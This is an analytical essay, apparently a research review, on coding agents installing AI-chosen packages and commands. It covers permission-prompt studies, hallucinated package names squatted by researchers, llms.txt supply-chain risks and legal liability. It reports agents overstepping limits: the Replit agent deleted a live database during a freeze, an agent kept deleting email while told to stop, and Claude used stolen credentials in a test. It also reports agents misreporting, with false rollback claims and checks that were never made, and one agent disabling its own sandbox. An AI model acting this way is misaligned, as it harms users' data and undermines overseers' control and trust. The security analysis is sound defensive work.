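Testers did worst on the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They rejected 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. The missed commands may have been harder to recognise as dangerous. The announcement doesn't give the number of different commands in the study, so one or two unusually difficult ones could also explain the pattern.

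The six extra catches would take a lot of time in practice, because they amount to only one for about every 176 dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 176,000 prompts to stop one command that the classifier had missed. At five seconds a prompt, that is roughly 240 hours. Without a classifier, the same person would stop a dangerous command about every 7,400 prompts, or ten hours. The rate of one in a thousand is only an illustration, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

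The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but it could also partly reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through them fastest. The announcement doesn't say whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point in the session.

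### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran the study to justify a change to its own product, and it chose the commands, the testers and the comparison. A week after the announcement, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. The company's choices could have affected the size of the gap between 14% and 89%. Its interest in the result doesn't make the counts wrong, though, and with more than a thousand testers, chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large.

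The testers were also paid participants in someone else's test environment, so they had less reason to stop at a destructive command than a developer whose own work it would delete. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain guide to what developers do at work. The drop during a session is probably a better guide, because the early and late prompts had the same artificial setting.

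Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether some people reliably catch such commands and others never do, or whether people become more careful after catching one.

The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the experiment. This matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, which would make it useless. Auto mode evidently did not do that, since Anthropic reported in the earlier article that it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. But it also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. In the same article, Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip permissions, and says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

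For packages, the most important limit is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a person could in principle recognise the danger from the text. A malicious package with a plausible name gives no such sign, so developers would probably reject it even less often. The classifier's 89% doesn't apply to such packages either.

The August announcement also gives some evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, auto mode would look better than it was if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily than harmless manual-approval ones. The users of the two modes may also have been doing different work.

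### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

In answer to another question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read them carefully. Both figures also seem inflated compared with the experiment's 13.6%, although different people took part. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes skips the prompts altogether, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

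Developers do, however, check some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to allow an action that only reads. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that did not fit the task, and 56% said they would never let an agent act as the system's administrator.

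These rules of thumb are sensible, but they don't suit packages very well. A request to run `pip install tabula` usually needs no special privileges, deletes nothing and comes when the developer expects an installation. The package also fits the task, at least by its name. An invented name fits even better, because the model made it up for that task. Some interviewees said they hesitate to allow package installation, and one said they would pay more attention to it, but this helps only if it leads them to look the package up.

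### Careful reviewers, careless approvers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found little sign that developers who read an agent's code closely also read its approval prompts closely. They surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, using the internet and running destructive commands. Of the people surveyed, 64% said that they often approve at least one type without close review.

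| Group | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Review less of the code, or less carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Know of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between careful and less careful code reviewers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Wu and colleagues suggest that code review and action approval are separate checks. Reviewers can return to changed code later, but when prompted to approve a command, they have to predict what it will do while in the middle of other work.

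The habit of inspecting the list of changes line by line did seem to carry over to approving actions. People who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. That may just mean that careful people do both.

The result for people who knew of incidents is more surprising, because one would expect that knowledge to make them careful. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't just that heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Some people may have learned of an incident because their own careless habits caused it. People who tend to tick many boxes in a survey would also produce this pattern. So the survey doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little reason to hope that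 publicising them will make people read prompts.

The 64% figure counts anyone who often approves even one type of action without a close look. The share for each type was lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers had to discard nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered implausibly fast.

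Still, 63% of developers named approval requests or warnings before risky actions, more than any other safeguard. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Many developers may therefore learn which commands ran only from these prompts.

### What went wrong when agents damaged files

Zhong and colleagues studied approval by starting with failures. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

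User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both. The researchers also blamed the model in 168 reports and the harness, the program around the model, in 218.

The 80 reports do not show that turning prompts off is more dangerous than leaving them on. Comparing the risks would require knowing how much work agents do in each mode, and people mostly report events that are dramatic or reveal a bug. The 31 reports are more informative, because in those cases a more attentive developer might have done no better.

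Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% described data that took substantial effort to restore. Version control usually preserves a project's code, but 42% of the reports of harm or attacks involved files outside the project, which may not be under version control.

### Complacency or a different kind of supervision

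Developers who stop reading prompts may supervise their agents in another way. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

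Some of that increase comes from turning off the prompts, because a new user can refuse a command when prompted, but a user without prompts has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

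The increase in interruptions is less certain when counted per action instead of per turn. In Anthropic's June data, a message from someone with little expertise in the task led to about five actions, and a message from an expert led to about 12. If new users resemble the first group and experienced users the second, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a task is not the same as long use of a tool, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while supervision of each action stays the same or declines.

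People who watch their agents interrupt mostly to steer the work. In Anthropic's February data, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. The next most common was that the agent was slow or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

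Watching an agent work and stopping it when necessary is real supervision, and for steering it is probably better than a prompt for every command. A developer who sees an agent building the wrong feature can stop it after a minute and lose little. Approving commands automatically does not by itself make such a developer complacent, particularly in a sandbox.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works much less well for packages. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a malicious install script may need only a few seconds. A developer who is watching will see an ordinary install command, and the script may have finished before anything looks wrong.

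Developers could make up for this by limiting what the agent can reach before it starts, and half of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they set limits in advance. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who delegate most take more precautions. None of their 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards showed a significant link, and developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review.

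## Incidents in which an AI's choice was installed or run

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment only appeared on the testers' screens. In the cases below, a person or an agent installed the package or ran the command after an AI had chosen it or passed on someone else's choice. Researchers staged some of these cases to show what could happen, others were accidents, and one was probably an attack.

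### The huggingface-cli package

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a terminal tool that people run by typing `huggingface-cli` but install from a package called `huggingface_hub`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no such package. Lanyado then published a harmless package under that name. Willison (2024), summarising Lanyado's post, reports 30,000 downloads in the next three months.

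This was a demonstration that did no damage. A developer could have caught the mistake by comparing the model's command with Hugging Face's instructions. Until Lanyado registered the name, pip would also have reported an error. Afterwards the installation succeeded, and developers who already had the real tool through another package might not have noticed anything wrong.

At least one large company, Alibaba, published the mistaken command in its installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator, according to a 2024 report by The Register that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Anyone who followed those instructions had less reason to check the command, because it came from a well-known company instead of a chatbot. The project later removed it. The Register blamed AI for Alibaba's mistake, but a person who knew the tool only by its command name could have made the same mistake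 without AI.

The AI Incident Database entry lists Lanyado and the developers who used AI suggestions as the responsible parties, but not the companies that made the models. It also lists Alibaba among those harmed, which is hard to reconcile with the package being harmless.

### What a download count can prove

A download count shows how often computers requested a file, but not how many people installed the package, who or what recommended it, or whether any of its code ran.

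The number of downloads is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives just over 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, about half of Willison's figure for a similar period. One count may leave out some automated downloads. According to the article, AI answers, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes could all have led to the downloads.

Many downloads involve no developer. Security scanners and mirrors (copies of a registry) routinely fetch new packages. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, estimates that an npm package nobody uses gets 60–100 such downloads on its first day and none after that. Even the lower count for `huggingface-cli` averages about 165 downloads a day over three months, so routine scanning probably explains only a small part of it, if PyPI resembles npm in this respect. But a company's build server may reinstall every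 package whenever someone changes the code, and a few such servers could account for thousands of downloads. Download counts can also understate installs, because some companies keep a local copy of each package and install it many times from a single download.

During a test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude published a malicious package on the real PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Sophos reports that 15 real systems downloaded it. At least one belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs packages to look for malware, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The package stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its network. Claude published this package rather than recommending it, so the case is not evidence of how developers follow AI advice. Because automated scanners also download packages, the count of 15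 may overstate how many developers carelessly installed this one.

On its podcast, OpenSourceMalware presents an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of attackers exploiting a name that models invent. The download count can't show how many of those downloads began with a model's suggestion.

### An invented name in 237 repositories

Another invented name, `react-codeshift`, spread through files written for agents. It seems to blend the names of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools that rewrite JavaScript code automatically. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced it to a single commit (a saved set of changes) in one GitHub project on 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 agent skills, which are text files with instructions for particular kinds of task, all written by a language model. At least two contained commands to run `react-codeshift` with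 npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step.

Other people then copied the skills. By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories, about 100 of them direct copies of the original project. One user had put it in more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone translated a skill into Japanese and kept the command, and someone else changed the command to use bunx, a rival to npx, but kept the invented name.

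Each of these people could have caught the mistake by looking up `react-codeshift` or running the command once, because npm had no package by that name for almost three months. Eriksen found no sign that anyone had reviewed the original commit, and Aikido says that, at most, someone may have read it without testing it. The name kept spreading even though any agent that ran the command during those months would have got an error.

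On 14 January 2026, Eriksen prevented a possible attack by registering the name and publishing an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads that day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the 12 to agents following the skills. That is plausible, since downloads of an unused package normally stop after the first day, but a few people may have run the command themselves. None of the 237 repositories was a major project, and Eriksen knows of no harm. The article advises people who maintain skills to review them as code instead of treating them as documentation.

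It is fairer to compare these agents with real developers, who may also approve a package without checking it. Before npx downloads a package, it shows the name and asks for confirmation. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen, a security researcher working by hand, describes following a database tool's documentation in July 2025 to a package that did not exist. If a stranger had registered that name, Eriksen admits, "I would've just hit y." Nothing in the prompt would have distinguished malware from the real tool.

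### Install commands in company documentation

Companies' own documentation can contain the same kind of mistake, and agents increasingly read it without a developer involved. Some websites now publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to the site for AI agents that often includes setup commands. In August 2026, the researcher Alon Hertz reported on files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that files on 120 of the domains, or about 2%, referred to packages or web addresses that anyone could claim. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* credits the study to researchers at Pandex and counts 237 such references in 8,565 files. Some names were misspelled, while others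 belonged to software that had moved or no longer existed.

Hertz registered some of the package names and published harmless packages that reported each installation. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz describes as a Fortune 500 company's environment. A report from another such company followed within the hour, and dozens more came later. According to *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026), the packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these programs were the coding agents Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

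This is much better evidence than a download count because it shows that the code ran and that an agent started it. It doesn't show whether a person approved the command or whether the agent was in a sandbox. Hertz withheld the companies' names while they fixed the problem, so outsiders can't check which ones were involved.

Some developers may never have seen the documentation that the agent used. The fullest summary of the study, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026, in Japanese), describes further tests with five model configurations and two agent programs. In these tests the task named only a vendor, and in some of them the agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unclaimed package.

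A careful developer could easily have approved these installations, because the vendor's own documentation named the package. Only its registry page would have raised doubts, by showing that the package was brand new and its publisher unknown.

The company that published the file was better placed to check, since it should know which package names it owns. But perhaps nobody there had read the file closely. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two-thirds of them. Many of those may contain no install commands, so this is only weak evidence of where the mistakes came from. On Black Hills Information Security's podcast *AI Security Ops*, Bronwen Aker points out that the coverage of the study never explains their origin, and co-host Derek Banks suspects that companies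 have language models write the files.

Hertz also found that a stranger had already published an npm package with the same name as a command from Clerk, a company that provides login services. Clerk's documentation could lead an agent to request this package, although the real command comes in a package with a different name, as `huggingface-cli` does. The stranger's package sent details about the computer to an outside server during installation. Clerk corrected its documentation after Hertz reported the problem, and no victim has come forward publicly.

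This was probably an attack, but it may have been an uninvited test. Researchers who look for security flaws for rewards also publish packages that report back when someone installs them. According to OpenSourceMalware, such researchers were responsible for 25–41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database of security problems, between October 2024 and January 2025.

People who commented on the study disagreed about who was responsible. Banks held users responsible for anything a coding agent produces on their systems, saying "you own that". On this view, the companies whose agents installed the packages should have isolated those agents. Banks runs Claude Code in a container, partly because it has sometimes switched off its own built-in sandbox. But Banks also asked why Anthropic and OpenAI don't isolate their agents better. TechRadar recommends that companies clean up their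 documentation and stop agents from treating it as a list of commands to run.

### The deleted Replit database

Agents can also do damage with commands that involve no package. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days building software with an agent from Replit, an online coding platform. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. The agent did this during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

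This was an accident, and closer attention from Lemkin could not have prevented it, because the agent chose the command and ran it without showing it to anyone. Lemkin had in effect asked for a permission prompt, but in the conversation, where the agent could disregard the request. Only the program running the agent could have enforced one. Replit could also have prevented the deletion by keeping the development database separate from the live one.

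Afterwards, Lemkin did check the agent's claim that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. Fortune (2025) describes this as a manual recovery, while Vanlightly describes it as the rollback that the agent had ruled out. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described rollbacks as covering database changes, though it referred to the development environment. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

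The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These phrases, which news reports widely repeated, are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can easily produce a convincing confession whether or not it is true. The agent in Bagmar and Saraf's study similarly produced a convincing list of checks it had never made.

Replit accepted responsibility. NDTV reports that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks and began developing a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin blamed the tool for not following his instructions. The Stack's headline put the blame on Lemkin by describing the "vibe coding CEO" as the one who deleted the database.

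A few days later, Vanlightly came across a user, Anurag Gupta, whose files Gemini CLI had deleted while Gupta was just trying it out. A better-documented accident followed in February 2026, when Summer Yue asked an agent to look through an email inbox, suggest what to delete and wait for approval. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting email and continued while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

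Yue attributes the accident to the lost instruction. Yue had asked for a sensible safeguard, tested it, watched the agent and objected as soon as it went wrong. None of this helped, because the agent could delete email and Yue's only safeguards were messages to it.

### Where one check would have been enough

| Case | Kind | What could have stopped it in time | What people did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
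| `huggingface-cli` | Demonstration | Comparing the command with Hugging Face's instructions | An Alibaba project published the command | None |
| `react-codeshift` | Near miss | Looking up the name before copying the skill | Eriksen looked it up and registered it | None |
| Packages named in llms.txt files | Demonstration | The publisher checking its own file, or the user reading the registry page | Unknown | None |
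| Clerk's command name | Probably an attack | The same | Clerk corrected its documentation afterwards | No known victim |
| Replit database | Accident | A separate live database, or an enforced prompt | Lemkin tried to recover the data despite the agent's advice | Temporary loss of data |
| Yue's inbox | Accident | No permission to delete, or an enforced prompt | Yue objected in the conversation | Deleted email |

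In all four package cases, a person could have found the mistake in a minute or so, but no single check would have caught all four. Hugging Face's documentation would have exposed the wrong command for its tool, but the faulty llms.txt files were themselves official documentation. The npm registry would have shown that `react-codeshift` did not exist, but only until Eriksen registered the name. A developer who reads both the vendor's documentation and the registry page would catch more of these mistakes than a developer who reads only one of them.

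One lookup of `react-codeshift` in October 2025 would have kept it out of 237 repositories. After that, everyone who copied or used the skills had to make the same check separately, and each had some reason to assume that somebody already had. The person who publishes a command can protect the most people with the least effort, but has little to gain because strangers would bear most of the loss.

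In the Replit and inbox cases, the outcome depended on which data the agent could change. Someone had decided that before the work began, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision. Telling people to be more careful would not have helped, because Lemkin had no command to read before it ran, and Yue could see what was happening but could not stop it by objecting.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

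Several of these cases are public because Lanyado, Eriksen and Hertz searched for names that were open to abuse and then registered some of them. Their results show that people and agents will install such packages, but not how often they encounter a hostile one. The 2% of domains in Hertz's study is a rate of faulty documentation at large companies. Multiplying it by the number of llms.txt files on the web would not give a sound estimate of how many installations go wrong, partly because most of those files are never read (Ahrefs, *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*).

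The accidents became public because Lemkin and Yue described them online, and a deleted company database attracts attention. A developer who loses an afternoon's work to an agent will probably tell a few colleagues at most, and someone who installs the wrong PDF package may never find out. Public reports therefore overrepresent dramatic failures.

None of the four package cases has a known victim who lost anything. That is consistent with the low rate of malicious names in Churilov's data, but packages may also have stolen passwords without anyone tracing the theft back to an AI's suggestion.

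Estimating how often such incidents happen would require records of everything a known group of agents installed, including the installations that went well. Hertz's packages recorded which agent installed them and when, but nobody has published how many other packages the same agents installed that day.

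## Who answers for a choice the AI made

Commentators on Hertz's study disagreed about who was responsible for the packages the agents installed. Contracts and laws already settle part of that question, but they mainly assign accountability for the result, often regardless of who could have checked the packages.

### Seven parties

When a coding agent installs a package for a product that the developer's employer sells, at least seven parties can affect the outcome or suffer from it.

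| Party | What it can see | What it can prevent | What it has usually accepted in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The prompt, if there is one, and the changed files | One installation, by refusing it | The duty to review, on a personal account; otherwise the employer's rules |
| Employer | Its own settings, and logs if it keeps them | Agents running without a sandbox or using unapproved sources | The toolmaker's business terms, and obligations to its customers |
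| Tool's maker | The command before it runs, and patterns across many users | Uninformative prompts and unsafe defaults | Almost nothing for a bad choice |
| Model's maker | Test results, and often the conversation | Some invented names and outdated versions | Some copyright claims, for business customers |
| Registry | Each package's age, publisher and contents | Further downloads, by removing a package | Very little |
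| Package's author | The package's code | Flaws in it | Nothing, since most open-source licences disclaim all warranties |
| Product's user | Usually none of this | Very little | The product's own terms |

If the package is malicious, whoever wrote it should answer first, but victims can seldom find that person, so in practice the dispute is about who else is responsible.

Some companies have two of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it uses, and GitHub makes Copilot and runs npm. Toolmakers and registries can see patterns that no single developer can, yet they have accepted little responsibility for bad installations. That doesn't prove they are at fault, because a registry that vouched for every package would have to inspect them all and might have to stop accepting packages from strangers.

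### What the tools' terms require

GitHub's terms for individual users, in force since 27 April 2026, make users "responsible for reviewing, testing, and validating" any AI output before use. A user who builds AI output into a product must also cover GitHub's costs if someone brings a claim over that output. Companies usually have separate agreements.

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Anysphere added that clause in June 2025. Under another clause, users who turn on the feature that runs code without asking assume all the risks, including data loss and security vulnerabilities, and must arrange suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring.

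Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to accept responsibility for all "Actions", which are things the service does on their behalf, such as manipulating software. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended". Under such terms, someone in Summer Yue's position would be responsible for email that an agent deleted while being told to stop.

Anysphere and Anthropic both limit what they owe an individual to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120.

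Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the business customer to evaluate outputs and decide where human review is appropriate. Except for claims that each side promises to defend, they limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees and exclude lost data and profits. If a company pays $100 a month for each of ten developers, the limit is $12,000. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that its service or outputs infringe intellectual property, but not against claims that arise from combining outputs with technology from elsewhere. The promise therefore probably wouldn't help a company whose agent installed a package with an unsuitable licence.

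A toolmaker that builds on Claude under the standard commercial terms accepts the duty to evaluate its outputs and must warn users to check factual claims independently. The toolmaker can then pass the duty to evaluate outputs on to those users, who know less about the model than the toolmaker or Anthropic.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine coding tools and finds that they consistently hold users responsible. The documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did alone. Treude argues that this made sense when the model only completed a programmer's lines of code, and proposes recording separately who started an action, approved the plan, carried out the change and merged it.

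Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, which examines the consumer terms of six AI services from the viewpoint of a customer in the EU. They conclude that users have responsibilities they cannot materially fulfil, because they get no information about how the model works and no control over it. This is only partly true for packages. A developer can check one named package by opening the project's page, without understanding the model, but cannot check the dozens of packages that come with it.

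Claude Code users can delegate the review of an action but remain responsible for it. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the user is responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. In auto mode, the documentation says that a classifier reviews actions "instead of you", but the consumer terms still hold the user responsible for every action. Holding the user responsible is hardly less problematic with manual approval, since most people in Anthropic's own experiment failed to reject a clearly dangerous command.

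In the toolmakers' defence, disclaimers like these are normal for software, and a company that charges $20 a month could not insure every business its customers might damage. Developers never had anyone to sue over a bad free package either, but they used to choose the package themselves.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects can't rely on an employer to answer for a contribution, so many require a named person to do so. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution. A person adds that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The person who signs must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

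The policy shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. At first, contributors also had to name the agent and model in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. During discussion of the change, the documentation's maintainer noted that at least one colleague was deleting the tags anyway. By November the policy page no longer mentioned a tag, though it still referred contributors to separate guidelines on AI-generated content.

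Recording which model helped write a change may be of little use to a kernel reviewer, but it could be more useful to a project that installs many packages, because models repeat their mistakes. If a model keeps inventing a certain package name, a maintainer could search for the changes that model helped write.

Other projects have set different rules. Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy in 2025 that allows AI assistance but holds the contributor accountable for the result. Gentoo, another distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The QEMU project, which develops a computer emulator, decided in 2025 to decline such contributions because it doubted that contributors could honestly certify where the code came from.

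The sign-off is limited as a security measure because it certifies the right to submit code, not the code's quality. Kernel rules also require signers to review the code, but a maintainer who receives a signed patch can't tell whether the signer read it.

### Duties under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties" so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty covers free open-source packages and makes no exception for packages that an AI selected.

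The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of due diligence. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer might check a component's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run extra tests. Many of these checks resemble the ones developers seldom worked through before AI. A company could delegate them to an agent, but it would still need reason to believe that the agent had done them.

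The due-diligence duty applies from 11 December 2027. In September, Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) still gave that as the date most companies were preparing for. A manufacturer that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Some reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). If a package steals a developer's credentials and an attacker could use them to put malicious code into the product, the theft probably counts as a severe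 incident.

The Act leaves out several of the seven parties. Someone who publishes a package without making money from it is not a manufacturer, and neither is a registry that merely hosts packages. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. The law therefore places the duty on the company that sells the product, which has a budget and the final say over what goes into it. But the duty is to protect the product, so it may not cover a package that only steals personal passwords from a developer's laptop.

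The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers covered harm from a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the defect is in a free open-source package, the company that built the package into a commercial product can be liable, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. The manufacturer can't escape this liability by contract, so a $100 limit in the terms would not defeat a valid claim.

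But the directive would help few victims of a bad package. Only people can claim, not companies. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for professional purposes. A hobbyist whose agent destroyed family photographs might have a case against the toolmaker if a court found the agent defective. A company whose password was stolen would have no case, and its customers would not have one merely because someone had copied their data.

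Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing how people respond to permission prompts. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

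But "high-risk" refers to listed uses such as hiring, and to AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list, even if a developer uses it to write software for a listed use. An amendment also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, Article 14 is useful mainly as a model of what a law could require of coding tools. Its wording also has a weakness, because Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

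### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Victims rely mainly on contract and negligence law. Terms of service strongly affect these cases, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses outside a contract.

Regulators have nevertheless treated companies as responsible for known flaws in the third-party code they use. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source framework that the company had failed to update, and took data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other authorities. In 2022 the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to deal with a serious flaw in Log4j, another open-source component. Neither case involved AI, but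 a company that is responsible for outdated packages its employees choose would have trouble arguing that an AI agent's choices are exempt.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault, so the law doesn't decide how a toolmaker and its customer should divide the loss.

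No published court decision or enforcement action seems to concern a package or command that an AI chose. The closest precedent may be *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using an AI tool but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file. Like an invented package, an invented case has a name that looks right, and one search would expose it. However, the judge found that the lawyers acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them, which is not comparable to a developer missing one bad package.

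### Whether anybody is responsible

Some philosophers doubt that someone is always to blame for such harms. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would then be unjust to blame either of them and senseless to blame the machine.

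Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices. People decide whether to release a system they can't fully control, and they can settle in advance who will answer for it. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that at least some of them still work when machines are unpredictable.

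Coding agents give another reason to doubt the responsibility gap. Tests such as Churilov's show roughly how often a model will invent a package name, even though its maker can't predict which name it will invent. A car company can't predict which brake will fail either, but it still answers for a foreseeable rate of failures. Matthias might reply that knowing the rate justifies making someone pay but doesn't justify blame. That seems right, but the distinction matters less for a company than for a person who could lose a job and a reputation.

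### The person who ships the code

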